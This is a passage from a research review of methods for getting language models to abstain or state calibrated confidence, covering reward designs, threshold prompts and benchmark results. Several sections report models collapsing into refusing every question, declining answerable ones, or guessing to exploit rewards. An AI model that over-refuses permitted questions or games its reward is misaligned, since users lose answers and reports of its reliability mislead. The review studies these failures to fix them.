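| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

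KARL recovered many of the correct answers that the three-level reward had lost, but it also allowed more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues rate KARL above the three-level reward for both models, using a score that penalizes heavy abstention. KARL is better for Llama (26.0 against 23.4) but worse for Qwen (2.1 against 6.8) when the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

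The new reward can also penalize abstaining because of a lucky guess. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of eight attempts will be correct 57% of the time, and KARL will then penalize any attempt in the group that abstained. When all the questions in the first stage used the two-level reward, instead of a mixture of rewards, Llama stopped abstaining completely, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

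*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) keeps the three-level reward and adjusts only the abstention's advantage, adding 1 minus twice the share of correct answers among the replies that attempt one. In the first example, one of three attempts was correct, so the abstention's advantage rises by 1/3, from 0.30 to 0.63. Adding 1/3 to the abstention's reward instead would have changed the group's mean and standard deviation, lowering the correct answer's advantage from 1.51 to 1.35.

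The evidence for this adjustment is weak. In one training run, TIAR beat the three-level reward on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets, and average accuracy was about the same. The adjustment also strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues warn about. In a group of three wrong answers and one abstention, it raises the abstention's advantage from 1.73 to 2.73. Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, which may be too few to show whether this causes problems.

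A reward can also treat abstentions and correct answers alike. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a reply 0 points if it contradicts documents found on the web and 1 point otherwise. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 44% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A model could earn full reward by always abstaining, and the researchers rely on the KL penalty to prevent this. They also stop training if performance on any test of general ability drops by more than 10%. This rule may matter as much as the KL penalty, which becomes very weak during a collapse.

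### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. A model that states 80% confidence receives a reward of 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong.

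If the model's chance of being right is p, it earns the highest average reward, p², by stating p as its confidence. At p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 95% earns about 0.24. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were the Brier score alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

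Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other benchmarks | Calibration error on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Two-level reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
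| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other benchmarks it halved the error to 21 points, which is still too large for a user to rely on the model's stated confidence. That confidence separated right from wrong answers only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, though the two-level reward scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

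Che and colleagues use a similar reward to fix collapse. The model never abstains in training, so it can't learn to abstain on every question, and developers apply Chow's threshold to its confidence afterwards. Che and colleagues give correctness more weight than the Brier score because, under RLCR's equal weights, the incentive to improve disappears on a question where both accuracy and confidence are zero.

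When correctness was weighted twice as heavily, the share of questions the 1.5B model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model ended up answering 98% of questions, with an accuracy of 94%. The tests used confidence read from the models' hidden states, so they don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

### Likely to be wrong, or impossible to settle?

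All these rewards compare the model's answer with a recorded one, so they mostly teach it to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, rather than when the evidence leaves the answer open. For example, if nine out of ten shoppers with $10 buy three oranges, knowing that a shopper has $10 doesn't settle how many they buy. But a model that always answers "three" averages 0.8 points under TruthRL, compared with 0 for abstaining, so training would encourage that answer.

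A model can also make the opposite mistake, falsely claiming that a difficult but complete mathematics problem lacks a necessary fact. If the model has a 10% chance of solving the problem, TruthRL encourages it to abstain, and it would be fair for the model to say that it can't solve the problem.

Having the model state its confidence doesn't remove the difficulty. Damani and colleagues deleted one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of their training questions, but still scored replies against the original answers. If the missing paragraphs would have settled a yes-or-no question, a model with no other clue should state 50% confidence. It should also state 50% if it has every paragraph but gets such questions right only half the time. A user who sees 50% therefore can't tell whether evidence is missing or the model is unreliable on that kind of question.

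To teach a model to recognize underdetermined questions, developers need labels based on the evidence, not on whether the model answers correctly. They can make these labels by removing a necessary fact or, as in SILICA, by checking every hypothesis. On an underdetermined question, abstaining is the correct reply, and a definite answer should earn no reward even if it happens to match the deleted fact. Each such question also needs a matched version that the evidence settles, on which abstaining loses points.

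Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, follow most of this recipe. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model partly on the edited competition problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, with about 30% unanswerable questions in the reinforcement learning stage. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
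|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the right missing fact | −1 | 1 |

On an answerable question, abstaining earns less than a wrong answer, the reverse of TruthRL's order. Gu and colleagues' Judge-Then-Solve has the same penalty for abstaining. Suppose half the questions are answerable and the model can solve 60% of those. The model then averages 0 points if it always abstains (with the right explanation when there is one), 0.3 if it always answers, and 0.8 if it makes the right choice every time. Without the penalty, always abstaining would average 0.5 and beat always answering.

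Liang and colleagues tested these choices by removing one part at a time. The last column gives the decision signal, the difference between the two abstention rates.

| | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Decision signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | −0.09 |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 0.48 |
| No penalty for unnecessary abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 0.46 |
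| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.04 |

Training on unanswerable questions taught the model to distinguish them from answerable ones. The penalty mostly changed how readily the model abstained, since the decision signal was almost the same without it. After full training, the model correctly identified the gap in 81% of the cases where it was right to abstain. However, it solved about 10 percentage points fewer answerable questions than the version trained without unanswerable ones. The test also drew on the same datasets as the training examples.

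Under this reward, a model that knows a problem is complete but can't solve it earns more by guessing than by admitting it can't. A better reward would penalize the model for falsely saying "the information doesn't settle it", but not for saying "I can't work this out". The reward in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* already ranks some replies to missing-premise problems, giving the most for asking for the missing fact, less for a conditional answer, and less still for abstaining.

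Developers can also label factual questions based on the questions themselves, regardless of what the model knows. In the training data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the label is "I don't know" if the answer depends on an unstated source or date, such as a current statistic with no year given. Clearly dated historical questions keep their answers.

### Does one skill carry over to the other?

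Training on factual questions may help models a little in abstaining on problems with missing premises. Pan and colleagues trained models on CRAG, where every question has a recorded answer, then tested them on unanswerable word problems. Llama abstained on 65.5% of them after training with the three-level reward and 63.8% with TIAR, compared with 61% to 62% for three methods without online reinforcement learning. Qwen3 8B abstained on about 97.5% with either the three-level reward or TIAR, but two of the other three methods reached about the same rate.

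The comparison doesn't include the models before training, so they may already have had most of this ability. The small differences between methods suggest that they did.

The evidence that abstention transfers from questions with missing premises to other questions is somewhat better. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark that Liang and colleagues did not use in training, their model abstained on 40.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 30.0%. Unnecessary abstention rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%, so the model became more selective, not just more cautious. It also abstained on 91.4% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, up from 82.3%, but that result has no answerable questions for comparison, and many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions can be recognized by their style.

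## Stating the price of a wrong answer in the prompt

A reward fixes the penalty for a wrong answer during training, but the harm that a mistake does depends on who is asking and why. A wrong guess about what an acronym means is a nuisance, while a wrong guess about how many people an elevator can carry could kill someone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, therefore propose stating the penalty in the prompt. Their instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold such as 75%. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs

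t / (1 − t)

points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The first version of the paper prints 2 for 0.75, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) By the break-even formula from the start of this report, answering then pays exactly when the probability of being right is above t.

Some exams for people have long deducted points for wrong answers and told candidates so in the instructions. Examples are India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and, in the past, the American SAT. Most tests of language models don't do this. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it below an answer with factual errors.

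*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in Nature, shows how much the choice of score matters. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns give the average score per question for three values of the penalty L, calculated from the published rates.

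| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −0.56 | −2.10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.46 |

o4-mini is better than GPT-5 mini if judged by accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5 mini scored lower in the first comparison only because it was more cautious. No fixed level of caution is best for every penalty for a wrong answer, so a model has to guess how cautious to be unless the prompt states the penalty. Stating it allows one model, in principle, to do best at every penalty.

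### Four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether a stated penalty would make a method for reducing errors look worthwhile. In this method, a model answers the same question twice and abstains if it judges its two answers inconsistent. The last three columns of the table give the average score for a penalty of 1, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

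| | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy with the check | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, rule stated | Net score, rule stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers, the check raised every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, most of all for Grok 4.

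Kalai and colleagues found that these models abstained more as the threshold t rose, in every case but one. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question.

Few widely used tests penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues mention the "net score" that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis does the same in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set a record on that benchmark in April 2026 by getting 57% of the questions right, but when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. That means about 38% of all its replies were wrong, for a net score of roughly 19 out of 100. If each wrong answer had subtracted 3 points instead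 of 1, the score would have been far below zero.

Kalai and colleagues accept that their proposal is artificial in one respect, because people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A developer could state one for them in the standing instructions of a medical or legal assistant, but this only works if the model follows the instruction.

### More abstention, but not because of the threshold

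Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with 500 short factual questions on 12 open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, covering three training stages each of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The prompts used the rule from the Nature paper, in which abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing. This rule has the same break-even point as the penalty. Some prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

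At t = 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average rate by 0.8 percentage points. The table gives abstention rates for the four finished models, the average of all 12, and two larger models that Moon added.

| | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With the line, t = 0.5 | With the line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
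| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of 12 | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

A rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase, but that can't be the whole explanation, because without the line there was plenty of room and abstention still fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose. Other changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, asking for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, while a line that allowed "I don't know" without mentioning a threshold resulted in 55% abstention.

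Moon argues that a model needs three things to follow a stated threshold successfully:

- It must treat abstaining as an available reply.
- It must apply the threshold to a probability of being right.
- It must have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it.

The line about "I abstain" helps only with the first. To test the second, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model following the rule would give an answer with a 70% chance of being correct at t = 0.5 but abstain at t = 0.9. The 12 models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Tülu 3's and SmolLM3's decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, which makes their results harder to interpret. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46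 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but neither abstained much more on real questions when the threshold rose.

Moon also checked whether the decisions were consistent across thresholds. A model that declines a question at t = 0.5 shouldn't answer it at t = 0.9, unless stating a different threshold changes its confidence in its answer. With the rule alone, models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on up to 40% for one model.

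Moon's results show that a high abstention rate under a stated rule isn't evidence that the model is following the rule. They don't contradict the Nature study, since the four frontier models are much larger and did abstain more as t rose.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can't apply a threshold, a short program can do it instead. Moon's version works as follows:

1. Tell the model never to abstain, and record its answer.
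2. In a fresh conversation, ask whether that answer is correct, and read off the probability the model gives to "True".
3. Correct this probability using questions with known answers. If answers rated 95% are right only 70% of the time, 95% becomes 70%.
4. Give the answer if the corrected probability is above t, and otherwise abstain.

The gain over always abstaining is the share of questions answered, times the amount by which their accuracy exceeds t:

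| | Answered, with the "I abstain" line | Accuracy | Gain | Answered, external threshold | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 0.025 | 46% | 71% | 0.092 |
| t = 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 0.008 | 17% | 82% | 0.012 |
| t = 0.9 | 8% | 81% | −0.005 | 4% | 89% | 0.001 |

The external threshold did clearly better at t = 0.5, where the models that were told they could abstain had refused many questions they would probably have got right. At 0.75 the difference is too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 neither approach produced a worthwhile gain. The advantage at 0.5 seems to come from answering more questions rather than choosing them better.

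The external threshold also depends on correcting the probabilities with questions like the ones users will ask. When Moon corrected them on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the threshold let through 29% of the answers at t = 0.75 and scored lower than always abstaining would have. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask therefore can't rely on it.

### Naming a reward for abstaining

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) let the model decide whether to answer but put more into the prompt. Their prompt offers 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 70%. They also ask the model to state its confidence and give it five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

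After each abstention, Zong and colleagues made the model guess anyway. This shows whether it had withheld answers that would have been wrong, which abstention rates alone can't reveal. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini gave these results:

| | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Would-be errors withheld | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
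| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |

I-CALM avoided most of the unnecessary refusals that a plain "I don't know" instruction caused. The effect was even larger for Llama 3 8B, which answered only 0.2% of the questions under the plain instruction. For GPT-5 mini, though, a simple cutoff on stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM. Averaged over three models, I-CALM separated likely errors from correct answers 28.7% better than the strongest alternative that answered the same number of questions.

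Even so, GPT-5 mini did not follow the threshold. Every answer it gave should have had at least a 70% chance of being right, but only 64.5% were right. Of the three parts of the prompt, the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect. Moon suggests that mentioning any such reward matters more than its size, which would explain why raising t did so little in Moon's tests.

Giving a model the option to abstain can also make it decline questions it can answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false questions sharply increased abstention in every model tested. Without that option, the models answered most of the same questions correctly.

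### Training one model for many thresholds

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, used a method called RLEC to train models to follow whatever confidence threshold the prompt states. An earlier attempt, ERT, put a random threshold in each training prompt and set the reward's penalty for wrong answers to match, but the model still behaved the same way at every threshold.

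He and colleagues trace that failure to GRPO, which can cancel the penalty when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as in Che and colleagues' example of seven abstentions and one answer. RLEC subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the same example, a right answer gets +0.875 at both t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, while a wrong one gets −0.875 at 0.5 and −7.875 at 0.9. An error at t = 0.9 counts nine times as much as a success, so answering does better than abstaining on average only when the model is right more than nine times out of ten.

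This creates another problem, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, and a few prompts with high thresholds can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by

(1 − t)ᵇ

With b = 1 and t = 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The break-even point stays at 90%, but no penalty is larger than 1. When He and colleagues kept b at 1 throughout, the model didn't learn to distinguish between thresholds, and when they kept it at 0, its abstention rate fluctuated sharply during training. So they raised b gradually from 0 to 1.

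Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, were trained on 30,000 questions, half from competition mathematics and half from HotpotQA. As the threshold stated in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Abstention and accuracy hardly changed in models trained with ERT or with TruthRL's fixed penalty.

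The next table gives averages over the eight benchmarks for the larger model. RLCR, Damani and colleagues' method for training a model to state its confidence, needed an external cutoff. The shortfall is how far the accuracy of the answers fell below the threshold t, averaged over ten thresholds. The score is 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining.

| | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall | Score |
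|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.3% | 0.130 | 0.088 |
| RLCR with a cutoff | 52.1% | 0.092 | 0.146 |
| RLEC | 52.4% | 0.083 | 0.188 |

RLEC did not reduce accuracy and scored best at this size, though RLCR scored higher on the smaller model (0.173 against 0.153). RLEC also allows finer control over abstention than RLCR, whose model output confidence values only in steps of 0.1. On competition mathematics, RLEC's abstention rose fairly smoothly as the threshold increased in steps of 0.01, up to 0.95, which is above the highest threshold used in training.

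The model was much weaker on obscure facts than its averages indicate. On SimpleQA Verified, the 30-billion-parameter model got 8.3% right when it answered everything, and its shortfall was 0.368. A model whose answers were right 9% of the time at every threshold would have almost exactly that shortfall. RLEC raised the model's score from −0.309 to −0.132 by making it abstain more, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable, and always abstaining would have scored 0. The model had learned to use a threshold but had not learned which obscure facts it knew, so it did not meet Moon's third requirement.

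He and colleagues also don't test whether RLEC holds up when the wording changes. That matters because Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on prompts with stated thresholds, and the request for a short reply undid the training. The share of questions the model answered at t = 0.75 rose from 1% to over 93%.

### When 15 of 16 explanations agree

Suppose a model met all three requirements perfectly. Would a threshold then make it abstain on underdetermined questions?

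Imagine that 16 invented languages fit the facts in a prompt and are equally likely. In 15 of them "helu" means fox, and in the other it means owl. "Fox" then has a probability of 15/16, or about 0.94. At t = 0.9, where a mistake costs 9 points, saying "fox" earns on average

0.9375 − 0.0625 × 9 ≈ 0.38 points

so the model should answer. Yet the evidence leaves the meaning open, and on a benchmark like SILICA the answer would count toward the false certainty rate.

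A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. At t = 0.95 the model would abstain here, but it would answer if 99 of 100 languages agreed. For any threshold below 1, if there are enough survivors, the model will give the majority answer even though one survivor disagrees and the question is still open. At t = 1 the penalty is infinite, and the rule becomes El-Yaniv and Wiener's, which allows an answer only when all survivors agree.

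The probability also depends on how we weight the languages. If the language where "helu" means owl is as likely as the other 15 together, "fox" has a probability of one half, even though the same 16 languages remain. Whether the evidence settles the question depends only on which languages are on the list.

A threshold can also make a model abstain even when the evidence settles the answer, such as when a mathematics problem includes all the necessary information but the model can't solve it.

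In SILICA's worked example, the surviving languages either all agree or split evenly, so an ideal reasoner with a threshold of 0.75 would make the same decisions as one that checks whether the survivors all agree. Questions with uneven splits, such as 15 to 1, would show which method a model uses.

The proposal was not meant to cover questions that depend on unstated context, such as whether someone asking about phones means cell phones or landlines. Kalai and colleagues note that their definition of an error leaves these questions out.

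### The best bet or proof

A best guess is enough when someone has to act now and each mistake does about the same harm. A traveler who sees "helu" on a zoo sign wants to know that it probably means fox. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, answering 1,000 such questions would earn about 375 points, while answering only when there is proof would earn none.

A linguist compiling a dictionary needs to know about the sixteenth language, because the entry "fox" implies that the evidence established that meaning. Proof also matters when later steps build on the answer. If a conclusion depends on ten independent answers, each with a 15/16 chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 52%.

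Odds of 15 to 1 are also unreliable when somebody can deliberately create the exception. If a bank accepts any document that would be genuine under 15 of 16 possible explanations, a forger will make one that meets that standard. And some conclusions are unfair without proof, whatever the odds. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a bias test that includes a question about two people of different religions seen running from a bombing. It asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that we can't tell.

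Getting more information is often better than either guessing or declining to answer. When the penalty is 9, the rule for clarifying questions says the model should ask for another fact before answering "fox" if asking reduces its score by less than 0.0625 × 10 ≈ 0.63 points. If it can't ask, it can still give an answer that is useful to both the traveler and the linguist: "Probably fox. Fifteen of the 16 languages that fit these facts give that meaning, and one gives owl."

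### Two properties, two signals

To give a reply like that, a model has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and, separately, whether the question has a settled answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether one confidence score can measure both. Five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from SelfAware. For each model, the questions fell into three groups: answerable questions it got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

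Wagner compared the probability that a model gave to its own words with a probe trained to detect answerability. These are the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standardized units:

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence separated correct answers from the rest but hardly distinguished wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The probe picked out the unanswerable questions but hardly distinguished wrong answers from correct ones. The pattern was similar in the other four models, and the probe still grouped wrong answers with correct ones when Wagner left all the wrong answers out of its training.

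A system can therefore set a separate cutoff for each property. Wagner limited both how often a system may answer unanswerable questions and how often it may answer wrongly. With Llama 3.1 8B, a policy with two cutoffs met both limits while keeping 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single cutoff on confidence.

Results on SelfAware overstate how well this works, because many of its unanswerable questions can be identified by their style. Word frequencies alone gave an AUROC of 0.87 in Wagner's sample, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the probes. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. On CREPE, confidence was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58. Probes reached 0.69 to 0.73, and word frequencies reached 0.59. When asked directly whether a question's premise was sound,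 four of the models scored 0.64 to 0.67 and the fifth scored 0.43.

A model can thus be as confident when it answers a flawed question as when it answers a sound one, so a threshold on that confidence won't catch the flaw. But neither data set has a case quite like that of the 16 languages. Most of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are ones that nobody can answer, and CREPE's questions need a correction. A closer test would give models the same facts with two queries, as SILICA does, and make the answer to one query very likely but not certain.
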